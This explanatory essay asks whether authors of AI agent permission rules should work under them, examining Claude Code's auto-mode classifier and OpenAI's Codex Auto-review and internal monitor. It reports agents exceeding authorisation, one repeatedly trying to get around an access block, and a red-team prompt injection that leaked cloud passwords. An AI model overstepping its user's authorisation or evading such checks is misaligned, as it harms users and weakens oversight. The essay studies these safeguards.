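# Requiring the authors of AI safety rules to work under them

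## What working under one's own rules could change

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that does software work for someone. It edits files, installs packages and runs commands on a real computer, so it can do damage, such as deleting a folder. The usual precaution is a permission prompt, which requires a person to approve the agent's next action before it runs. In Manual mode, Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the product's *permission modes* documentation.

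Anthropic's staff wrote the rule behind that prompt. An administrator at the deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system somebody else built) can tighten the rule or lock parts of it. The developer using the system works under that rule all day. If a harmful command gets through, it may harm the developer, but it may just as easily harm a colleague whose computing job fails partway through or a customer whose records leak, neither of whom saw a prompt.

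People at AI labs and deployers constantly decide what an agent may do unasked, what staff may type into a chatbot, and whose activity to log. An old and intuitive proposal would require them to work under the rules they write. Legislatures have long argued about the same idea for lawmakers.

### Terms

A control is any rule or mechanism that limits, checks or records what people or AI agents do. A policy author is someone who writes or sets a control that others must work under. Self-application means that policy authors work under their own controls, either by requirement or by custom. An exemption is permission for a named person or group to work outside a control that binds everyone else.

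A control can stop a harmless action (a false block, or false positive) or let a harmful one through (a miss, or false negative). Friction is the time, interruption and effort that a control imposes on the people under it. It comes from false blocks, but also from every prompt that somebody reads and rightly approves. Enough friction produces workarounds, where people avoid the control to get their work done, and approval fatigue, where they approve prompts by habit without reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' prompts, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed 115 more. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because they were judging themselves.

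Permission prompts are one kind of permission system, which decides before an action whether it may run. Under oversight and monitoring, the action goes ahead, and a log records it or a second model or security team checks it, either during the action or afterwards. Most people under a monitoring system notice nothing on most days, though they lose privacy and occasionally have an awkward conversation about a false alarm. Usage policies are written rules about what people may use an AI system for or feed into it, such as a ban on pasting customer data into an outside chatbot. Their friction is the hardest to see, because people who obey don't ask, and nothing records the work they didn't do. An author should therefore learn a good deal from a week under a permission system, but may learn almost nothing from a week under a monitoring system.

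Self-application is easy to confuse with other ways of finding out how a rule works. Consulting users means asking them, as Salerno and colleagues did, while user testing means watching them. In an audit, somebody independent checks whether the rule does what its authors say. Anthropic used several of these methods when it replaced most of its prompts with an automated checker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recounts that a research vendor ran paid testers through a coding exercise, the safety startup Apollo Research attacked the checker to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic's own staff worked with it as their default. The staff's daily use counts as self-application only for employees who helped make the rules. For other employees it is dogfooding, a company's use of its own product in daily work.

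The distinction matters because consultation is easy and draws on more people's experience than just one author's. If working under their own rules only shows authors where those rules cause friction, a decent survey might show this better.

### Knowledge and motive

The case for self-application is partly that it would show policy authors how much a rule interrupts people, which they can otherwise underestimate even when they know that it does. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) gives the best-known account of how this affects security advice. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users who ignore such advice are often behaving rationally, because following it takes everyone effort every day and spares only a few people a rare harm. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year.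 Even advice that prevented every such attack would have to take less than 0.98 seconds a day to save more time than it used. An author who had to follow the advice would notice within a day or so that it took longer than that, but would not learn this from reports about victims.

Working under their own rules could also give rule-writers a motive to fix them. Many people know that a rule is annoying but leave it alone, because fixing it takes work and the annoyance falls on someone else. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that anyone whose actions could harm others should bear some of the damage. For example, cooks should taste their own food, and people who repair helicopters should be ready to take random flights on the ones they maintain. They also endorse Ralph Nader's proposal that people who vote for a war should make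 themselves or a relative subject to the draft. They argue that exposure removes the incentive to hide risks and, over time, removes the people who take bad risks, much as dangerous drivers eventually leave the road.

In the helicopter example, the mechanic is on board when a bad repair fails, so the mechanic is exposed to the consequences. A policy author who works under a permission prompt experiences all the friction that one user does, but is exposed to the harmful actions the prompt fails to stop only when they affect the author's own files. The rest affect colleagues, customers and strangers.

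The main objection to self-application is that it may give authors a strong personal reason to loosen a rule meant to protect somebody else. Herley's arithmetic implies that some rules should be loosened, but an author's discomfort doesn't show which ones, because it is the same whether a rule is useless or vital.

The nearest experiment on how often authors would do this gives the objection only partial support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action as it came up. Another group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group that wrote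 rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for the group that decided case by case.

The rules weren't lax, though that looks like people going easy on themselves. Only 10 of the 140 were "allow" and 114 were "ask", but participants usually said yes when the assistant asked. They were writing rules for themselves in a simulation, with no third party to hurt, so Yan's result doesn't show authors trading away other people's safety. But it is evidence against the idea that writing a rule and then living under it is enough to make a person careful.

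### A worked example

An author's experience of the control is likely to be lopsided. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person's agent takes 200 actions a day and that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The control blocks 1% of harmless actions and misses 20% of dangerous ones.

| | One person, one day | One person, 250 working days | 1,000 people, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 200 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
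| False blocks | about 2 | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 0.02 | 5 | 20 |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 0.016 | 4 | 16 |
| Misses | 0.004 | 1 | 4 |

The person encounters two false blocks a day and, on average, one miss in a working year. If dangerous actions turn up independently of one another, the chance of a year without a miss is about 37%, and of a quarter without one about 78%. An author who works under the rule for three months before revising it will have encountered roughly 125 false blocks and most likely no misses, although a company of 1,000 such people averages four misses a day.

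The error rates are plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' sessions, and let through 17% of 52 dangerous ones. The figure of one dangerous action in 10,000 is a guess.

Suppose the author loosens the rule so that it produces half as many false blocks but twice as many misses. The author then has 250 fewer interruptions a year and one more miss. At two minutes per interruption, that saves a little over eight hours for each extra miss. The ratio is the same for the whole company, where misses rise from four a day to eight. The change is worthwhile if the average miss does less than eight hours of damage. An overwritten scratch file does less than that, and a wiped customer database does vastly more. The author can't tell from a year of their own work which kind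 of miss is more common.

Working under their own rules could also lead policy authors to give rare harms too little weight. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, review experiments in which people choose between, for example, a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. People who read the odds mostly accept the certain loss, while those who learn the odds by drawing outcomes one at a time mostly take the gamble, as if the rare loss counted for less than its probability warrants. Policy authors would face a similar choice, because the friction from the rules is a small certain loss and they would learn about the harms the rules fail to prevent one outcome at a time.

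Seat belts are a close parallel. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, estimated in the 1970s that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. On each safe trip, a person who buckled up went to some trouble and got nothing for it. Safety officials look at a whole population taking many trips and see lives saved. Slovic and colleagues thought both views were reasonable. They then gave one group of volunteers the odds for a single trip and another group the odds over 40,000 trips, about fifty years of driving, where the chance of at least one disabling injury is about a third. Support for mandatory protection was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second. Each set of figures came with a statement arguing for the matching conclusion, so the numbers alone may not explain the whole difference. The remedy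 still carries over to policy authors, who can't experience four misses a day across a company but can read about them if somebody collects them.

Collecting misses takes work because, by definition, the control didn't flag them. Somebody has to notice the damage and report it, or look for misses with deliberate attacks. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, which is the sort of pooling the example calls for. It is less clear whether reading such a log changes anyone's behaviour. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The causation could run the other way, since people who supervise their agents less probably see more go wrong. Still, the finding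 is a reason to expect more from pooled incidents when they change the rule than when they only warn people.

### Four predictions

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that binds some policy authors to their own controls, exempts similar authors, and compares the rules each group writes. Real cases can still support or contradict four implications of the reasoning so far.

1. Friction falls. Authors who work under a control meet its false blocks daily and have both the power and a selfish reason to get rid of them. If authors put up with a bad rule for years while working under it themselves, that counts against the prediction.

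2. Misses fall only where someone pools incidents or goes looking for them. One author's experience contains too few misses to learn from. Without pooling, self-application should leave misses where they were, or raise them if the author loosens the rule.

3. Authors who can exempt themselves often will. Ordinary users already do it when the software lets them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports about agents and filesystems, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of them in part to user review; in 80, the user had let the agent act without any prompts. A policy author feels the same irritation and usually has more ways out. The exemption then costs the organisation the very knowledge that self-application was supposed to supply, and it does so first where the friction is worst.

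4. Authors who differ from the people affected overlook burdens and harms they don't share. Taleb and Sandis concede a version of this: the maker of a cancer drug shouldn't take it unless ill, so personal use can't be the test. With agents the gap can be as small as fluency. A prompt that shows only the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it runs whatever code the script contains. An engineer who would open the script out of habit may work under that prompt for a year and never discover that it tells an accountant nothing.

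## Anthropic: permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's engineers launched Claude Code on the assumption that its users could understand the commands they were approving. The agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval for most other things, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the average user as a developer, who knows what a deletion command does and already installs code from strangers several times a week. The engineers who wrote the approval rule were developers too, so they had much the same skills as the people working under it.

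Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to judge shell commands, so it had the agent's code run inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only the files in folders the user has chosen. This counts against the prediction that rule authors overlook burdens they don't share, at least when the difference between them and users is as obvious as whether somebody can program.

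### From prompts to a sandbox

Approval fatigue still appeared among the developers within weeks, and Anthropic's usage records showed people approving about 93% of prompts. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites company data showing that users with fewer than 50 sessions let actions through automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of this increase may be a change of method rather than neglect, since Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt the agent mid-task more often than new users do. They let it run and step in when it goes wrong, so this method depends on their noticing errors.

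In 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent's commands. Inside it the agent can read files and can write within the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Because the boundary holds even when nobody is paying attention, most commands inside it can run without a prompt. In its original post about the sandbox, from October 2025, Anthropic reported that prompts fell by 84% in internal use.

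The sandbox shows that an author who wants less friction doesn't have to accept more misses. But somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A developer who found both the prompts and the sandbox tedious could still turn off every prompt with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions".

### How auto mode works

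In March 2026 Anthropic offered customers on its Team plan a substitute for that setting. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and still recommended running it in an isolated environment. An action goes through these steps:

1. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule of the user's that would pre-approve almost anything, such as "allow every Python command". Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay in force.
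2. Actions on a fixed allowlist run immediately. These are mostly ways of reading and searching, which can't change anything.
3. File edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review and undo them with their version control system.
4. Everything else goes to the second model, a classifier. That includes shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. In the first stage the classifier gives a single yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
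5. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning in writing before it answers. Claude Code stops the action only if this second stage also says to block it.
6. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user gets prompts again.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic's engineers left out the explanations so that an agent couldn't argue the classifier into approving something, and the contents because an attacker can plant instructions there. A separate scanner checks for such instructions. When the engineers included the explanations and contents, the classifier did worse on their dangerous test cases. When they gave it only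 the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version they tested but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The user's messages matter because most of the classifier's work is deciding what the user authorised. It treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent starts deleting a batch of them from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

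### What employees' sessions supplied

That example comes from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In other entries, agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to run changes against a live database. When one employee told an agent to "cancel my job", it searched the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's.

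The engineers also took 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 dangerous ones from employees' sessions to test the classifier. In the dangerous ones, which the engineers call overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised. The engineers also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data out of the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
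|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but made misses on the real cases about two and a half times as frequent. For the same developer, whose agent performs 200 actions a day, one in 10,000 of them dangerous, the classifier would wrongly block 17 actions a day with the first stage alone and fewer than one with both. The developer would notice that difference within a morning. Misses would rise from about one every three years to a little under one a year, which the developer wouldn't notice. Across 1,000 such developers, misses would rise from about 1.3 a day to 3.4.

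On those assumptions, the second stage avoids roughly 7,800 false blocks for each extra miss, which looks worthwhile unless the average miss is very harmful. An author who tried both versions for a month would also have picked the second stage, but would have picked it just as readily if it had raised the miss rate to 60%, because most months would still have contained no misses. Anthropic's engineers could weigh the two error rates only because someone had collected the incidents.

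Even the false blocks are harder to notice than they were with prompts. The agent usually finds another route, so Anthropic considers one retry the typical result of a false block. A notification appears, but someone running four sessions at once may not look at it. For the user, auto mode has become more like a monitoring system, so the people who wrote it will learn less from using it.

The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) doesn't authorise overwriting the history of the shared code. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that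 did more good than harm.

The sample also omits actions that nobody noticed, because the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The engineers tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because those were the examples they had.

Some dangers never came up in ordinary work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws through Anthropic's security reporting channel in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, a downloaded project's settings file could make Claude Code run an attacker's command at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Employees could have worked on their own company's projects for years without encountering this. In February 2026, during a planned exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste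 in a prompt containing an inconspicuous instruction to send out the employee's cloud passwords. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. A classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes has little basis for blocking this, since the instruction came from the user.

Since March the engineers have tightened some rules and loosened others. The original classifier had more than twenty rules for blocking actions, while Anthropic's current documentation lists about 45 kinds of blocked action. One of them covers commands on a shared cluster that affect other people's jobs, which is similar to the "cancel my job" incident. The engineers loosened the rule on a project's main branch, the shared version that everybody builds on. In March the classifier blocked agents from sending changes straight to it. It now allows this if the changes break no other rule, though the server can still refuse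 them.

Anthropic gives no reason for this, but self-interested authors would be expected to loosen this sort of rule. Sending changes to the main branch is common and usually harmless, and when it goes wrong it hurts colleagues as much as the person responsible. However, this is only one rule, and the block would have been redundant on the many servers that already protect the main branch.

### The case for making it the default

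On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since become the default in terminals and in the VS Code editor on every plan. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Auto mode is also the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic.

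Anthropic began its case for the change by noting that users were by then approving 97% of the prompts. That is weak evidence of careless review, because nearly all the actions were presumably safe. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned something dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Stronger evidence is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which shows they were willing to push back when a question seemed worth their attention.

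The workarounds are stronger evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Most of these rules covered a language such as Python, in which an agent can write a program to do almost anything, so they removed nearly as much protection as turning the prompts off. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those sessions belonged to its own staff.

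Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people would catch. The testers worked on a coding exercise in an environment built for the study. They knew somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 89%.

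| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The study's biggest weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own code. Nothing they cared about was at risk, and approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment is fairly sensible if you are being paid to finish the exercise. Developers on their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6%, though it's hard to say how much more. This objection applies less to the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between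 different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Evidence from real sessions points the same way, though it has a different weakness. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

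But people choose which mode to work in, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers who do this for *Running auto mode in production*. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the technology company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. If many people work like Kunsman, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even if manual review were the better safeguard.

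In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The August results are compatible with that, because they compare auto mode with the average user. They also suggest that attentive people would lose little by switching, since auto mode caught 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers caught. But those commands were blatant, and the classifier let through 17% of the 52 real cases, which were subtler. Some of those cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

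Policy authors are probably more careful with security prompts than most people. An engineer who read every prompt and caught the occasional bad command could reasonably have concluded from that experience that the prompts worked. The engineer would have had to look at other people's behaviour to learn otherwise.

### How much of this came from using the tool themselves

Anthropic's engineers reduced the friction, as one would expect of authors who work under their own control, but prompts for each action remained the default for more than a year after they had noticed the fatigue. They also had other reasons to act. Customers faced the same prompts, and many were turning them off. Interruptions also limited how much work the product could do. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. According to Anthropic, business customers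 who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although people who choose a new mode early may be more productive anyway.

A company whose staff never used Claude Code would have had the same approval figures and the same commercial reasons to act, but it would have found it much harder to get the incident log and the 52 cases. Anthropic can ask an employee what an agent was supposed to do, whereas it can study customers' sessions only with their permission and often can't tell what the customers intended. Staff use is an advantage for this reason, but employees who had no part in writing the rules could have filled the log just as well.

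The clearest case of irritation leading to a better rule comes from a customer, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro. Its engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. Kai Zhou, one of the engineers, started building a substitute that sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out.

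Zhou had the skill to build a new control, and a reason to build it because the company had ruled out an exemption. A developer who could have turned the prompts off would have had much less reason to do so. The story comes from Anthropic's marketing and involves only one engineer, but it suggests that self-application may work best where exemptions are hard to get.

### The employee build

At least in March 2026, Anthropic's staff and its customers were using slightly different versions of Claude Code. On 30 March the company published version 2.1.88 with a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's more than 512,000 lines of source code. According to *Inside Claude Code* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the release.

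Programmers who studied Claude Code found that Anthropic built one version for employees and another for everyone else. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* (2026) counts at least 291 places where the code checks which version it is, and the build process removes employee-only code from customers' copies. The employee version had extra tools and gave the model extra instructions. Most of these differences don't involve permissions, but some do.

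The differences between the employee and customer versions that outsiders can read mostly made the rules stricter for employees. When Claude Code entered auto mode, it suspended more pre-approvals for employees than for customers. *Permission System* (2026), a chapter of an online book about the code, lists the additional ones, which include those for git (version control), curl (data transfer) and kubectl (control of computing clusters). If an employee had pre-approved every git command, those commands would still have gone to the classifier, while a customer's equivalent rule would have stayed in force. The leaked code also contained a dedicated checker for shell commands that worked only in the employee version. In the customer version it was an empty placeholder, according to a second analysis, Claude Code Internals' *YOLO Classifier*.

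When customers wrote their own rules for the classifier, these replaced Anthropic's defaults, so a customer could remove a protection, perhaps without meaning to. Employees' rules were added to the defaults, so employees could make exceptions but couldn't delete the underlying rules.

The most important difference is that the classifier used a separate set of rules for employees. Outsiders can't assess this difference because, as Claude Code Internals notes, the files containing both sets were missing from the leak. Another chapter of the online book, *YOLO Classifier* (2026), suggests that the employees' rules may have been more permissive, but that is a guess. It also describes a switch that put employees on the customers' rules, and interprets it as a way for Anthropic's developers to test what customers experience. The code doesn't show how often anyone used the switch.

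These are outsiders' readings, and they contain mistakes. *Permission System* describes auto mode as available only to Anthropic's staff, although Anthropic had offered it to Team customers that same month. The leak also covers only one version, from more than four months before auto mode became the default, and some of the differences between employees and customers have since disappeared. For example, customers can now choose the classifier model, which only employees could do in March.

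The separate rules make it harder to apply the results from the employees' 10,000 actions to customers, because Anthropic doesn't specify which set the classifier was using when it wrongly blocked 0.4% of those actions. Customers may also get more false blocks because the classifier treats anything beyond the current project as external by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the organisation's own systems. Anthropic's employees probably work with that information already filled in, whereas a new customer has to supply it.

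The only available customer figure doesn't suggest a large gap. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, correct or mistaken. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a one-in-ten chance of a false block, and many sessions surely have more.

None of the publicly documented differences between the employees' and customers' versions exempted employees, who faced rules at least as strict in each case. But the differences reduced what employees could learn about the customers' version. An Anthropic engineer could get tired of waiting for the classifier to check pre-approved git commands, for example, but a customer with the same pre-approval never had that wait.

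## OpenAI: full access and monitoring of its own coding agents

In January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience of developers that he had broken his own rule about Codex, the company's coding agent. When he first installed it, he resolved never to give it full control of his computer without checking what it was doing, but he gave in after about two hours. He assumed that other users were doing the same, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. He worried that because agents are so convenient and fail so rarely, people will gradually come to trust them and hope for the best, although the rare failures may be catastrophic.

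Altman gave an update on 3 February in an interview at a Cisco conference, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible* also covered. In the transcript, Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*, he says other people persuaded him he shouldn't run Codex that way. He now had two laptops "until I figure out how this is all going to work". He didn't say how he divided their use, but presumably the agent has full access to one and the other holds whatever he wants to protect.

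Altman gave in because the agent was so useful and seemed to do reasonable things. He didn't complain about the prompts themselves, but an agent is less useful when it has to wait for approval. That is still friction, and it comes more from the work that doesn't get done during the wait than from the clicking.

The story fits the prediction that people who can exempt themselves from a rule often will. Altman had chosen this rule and could explain why it mattered, yet he dropped it the same day. His evidence for doing so was thin. At 200 actions a day, two hours is about 50 actions. Even if one action in 100 were dangerous, an alarming rate, 50 in a row would turn out fine about 60% of the time. It also took other people to change his mind again, since by his account nothing had gone wrong on his own computer.

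One executive's story can't show how common this is. Altman also sells Codex, and a story about a product too useful to resist is good for sales. The story is an imperfect example of a policy author escaping a control, because the rule applied only to him. He didn't need an exemption, as a senior official might, since any user could turn the approvals off. OpenAI changed its rules in April, but it gave other reasons, and there is no sign that his experience played a part.

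### What Auto-review replaced

Codex normally works inside a sandbox like Claude Code's. OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox* describes the boundary and the settings that remove it. Until April 2026, most users chose between having Codex ask a person about every action outside the sandbox and running it without a sandbox.

| Mode | What Codex may do unasked | Who decides about anything else |
|---|---|---|
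| Default | Read files, edit the project folder, run local commands there | The user |
| Auto-review (since April 2026) | The same | A second Codex agent |
| Full Access | Anything, with no limits on files or network | Nobody |

In default mode, even a simple web request has to wait for the user's approval. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain that this frustrated people and often made long background sessions impossible. Some users switched to Full Access, some approved commands they didn't understand, and some wrote rules that let whole classes of command run outside the sandbox. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", the same sort of rule Anthropic found among its customers. One settings file gave Codex standing permission to start another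 copy of itself with all the protections off.

So OpenAI employees were making holes in their own company's sandbox. Each hole made one person's work easier and probably made that person less likely to press for a better rule. OpenAI found the holes by examining its internal traffic. An engineer who stayed in default mode and put up with the prompts could not have learned about them from experience.

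With auto-review, a second Codex agent decides, instead of the user, whether Codex may do something outside the sandbox, such as edit a file elsewhere on the computer. If the reviewer refuses, Codex gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way or ask the user. Codex abandons the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

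The reviewer reads a shortened record of the session, which includes the agent's messages to the user and the output of its tools. Anthropic's engineers withhold both from their classifier. OpenAI's reviewer therefore has more context but is easier for the agent, or an attacker, to manipulate. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 99.3% of artificial cases involving planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the tests also covered deletions and tampering, though the researchers often agreed that the cases it let through weren't serious. Human and automated attackers have also found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

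### What staff use revealed

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the drop in interruptions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in default mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore cut interruptions from 720 to three, in line with the company's overall estimate of roughly 200 times fewer.

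The researchers estimated how often the reviewer wrongly blocks requests by checking how many of the requests employees approved in March it would also approve. It approved 99.1%. This measures agreement with employees, some of whom presumably approved requests out of habit. The remaining 0.9% could be false blocks or cases where the reviewer caught something the employee should have.

Staff use helped much less with misses. OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few of the rare, serious cases, so the researchers had to generate dangerous ones artificially. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of the artificial cases of overeager behaviour. Anthropic's classifier caught 83%, but Anthropic tested it on 52 real incidents, and artificial cases may be easier to recognise.

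By the end of April, Auto-review mode accounted for most of the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) used in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI. A minority of employees could account for most of that usage, because Auto-review makes long unattended sessions practical and those use the most tokens. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the rest was in Full Access.

At least some staff can no longer use Full Access, because OpenAI requires the sandbox on their copies of Codex. Administrators enforce this through settings that employees can't override, which OpenAI (2026) published in May. The settings also block some websites and require approval for unfamiliar ones, but they let common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run outside the sandbox without a prompt. OpenAI has since used the sandbox and Auto-review for its own persistent agents too.

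Administrators can vary the settings by team or group of users, so the requirement may not apply to everyone. OpenAI doesn't say whether it applies to Altman or to the administrators who write the settings. Those administrators can also learn about friction from Codex's logs, which record how often the network rules block something or trigger a prompt. OpenAI uses the logs to decide where the settings need adjusting. They cover far more work than an administrator could do alone, but they can't record a task that somebody gave up on before starting.

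A rule that protects staff can also keep them from seeing problems. In July 2026 users reported that a new model, GPT-5.6, was deleting files unexpectedly. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, looked into a handful of the reports and found that the deletions happened most often in Full Access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review running. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces, Sottiaux explains that the model would try to redefine the location of the user's home folder to make a temporary one, then delete the real home folder by mistake.

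A handful of reports can't establish how much riskier Full Access is. If most heavy users work in that mode, most accidents will happen there even if it is no riskier. The default sandbox's restrictions are stronger evidence than the number of reports, since the sandbox limits edits to the project folder, and deleting the home folder from inside it would have needed approval. Some developers also reported losing production databases, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, and the restrictions explain less about those losses. OpenAI responded by steering more users towards safer settings and adding safeguards.

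Employees who had to stay in the sandbox were unlikely to run into this fault, and customers using Full Access found it instead. This doesn't justify letting staff work without protection, but a company that requires its staff to use the safest version of a product will learn little from their work about what happens to customers who use a riskier one.

### A monitor that staff hardly notice

Since late 2025, OpenAI has also used a monitoring system to check its internal coding agents' sessions after they end, looking for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with internal security rules. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how the system worked in March. Within 30 minutes of a conversation's end, GPT-5.4 Thinking examined all of it, including the agent's written reasoning and everything it did with its tools. The model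 gave each problem a category and a severity, and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers.

The system covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. In five months it processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI's red teams (people assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses) were testing it. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which is for serious misalignment, such as an agent that consistently schemes against its users.

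The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, because employees report what they happen to notice, which is likely to be the most conspicuous misbehaviour. The comparison also leaves out any case that both the employees and the monitor missed. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports there were. If there were 20, a monitor that misses one in seven cases of that kind could still have caught them all. The absence of any top-level alert is weak evidence too, because the monitor assigns the levels. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the system misses in real traffic.

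The incidents the monitor did catch were useful. In one case, an agent that met an "access denied" error tried several times to get around it before settling on an acceptable method. The reviewers worked out that OpenAI's own instructions to the agent had encouraged this, a fault OpenAI found because somebody was collecting incidents from the whole company. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became less common but didn't stop.

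### What the monitor's designers could learn from being monitored

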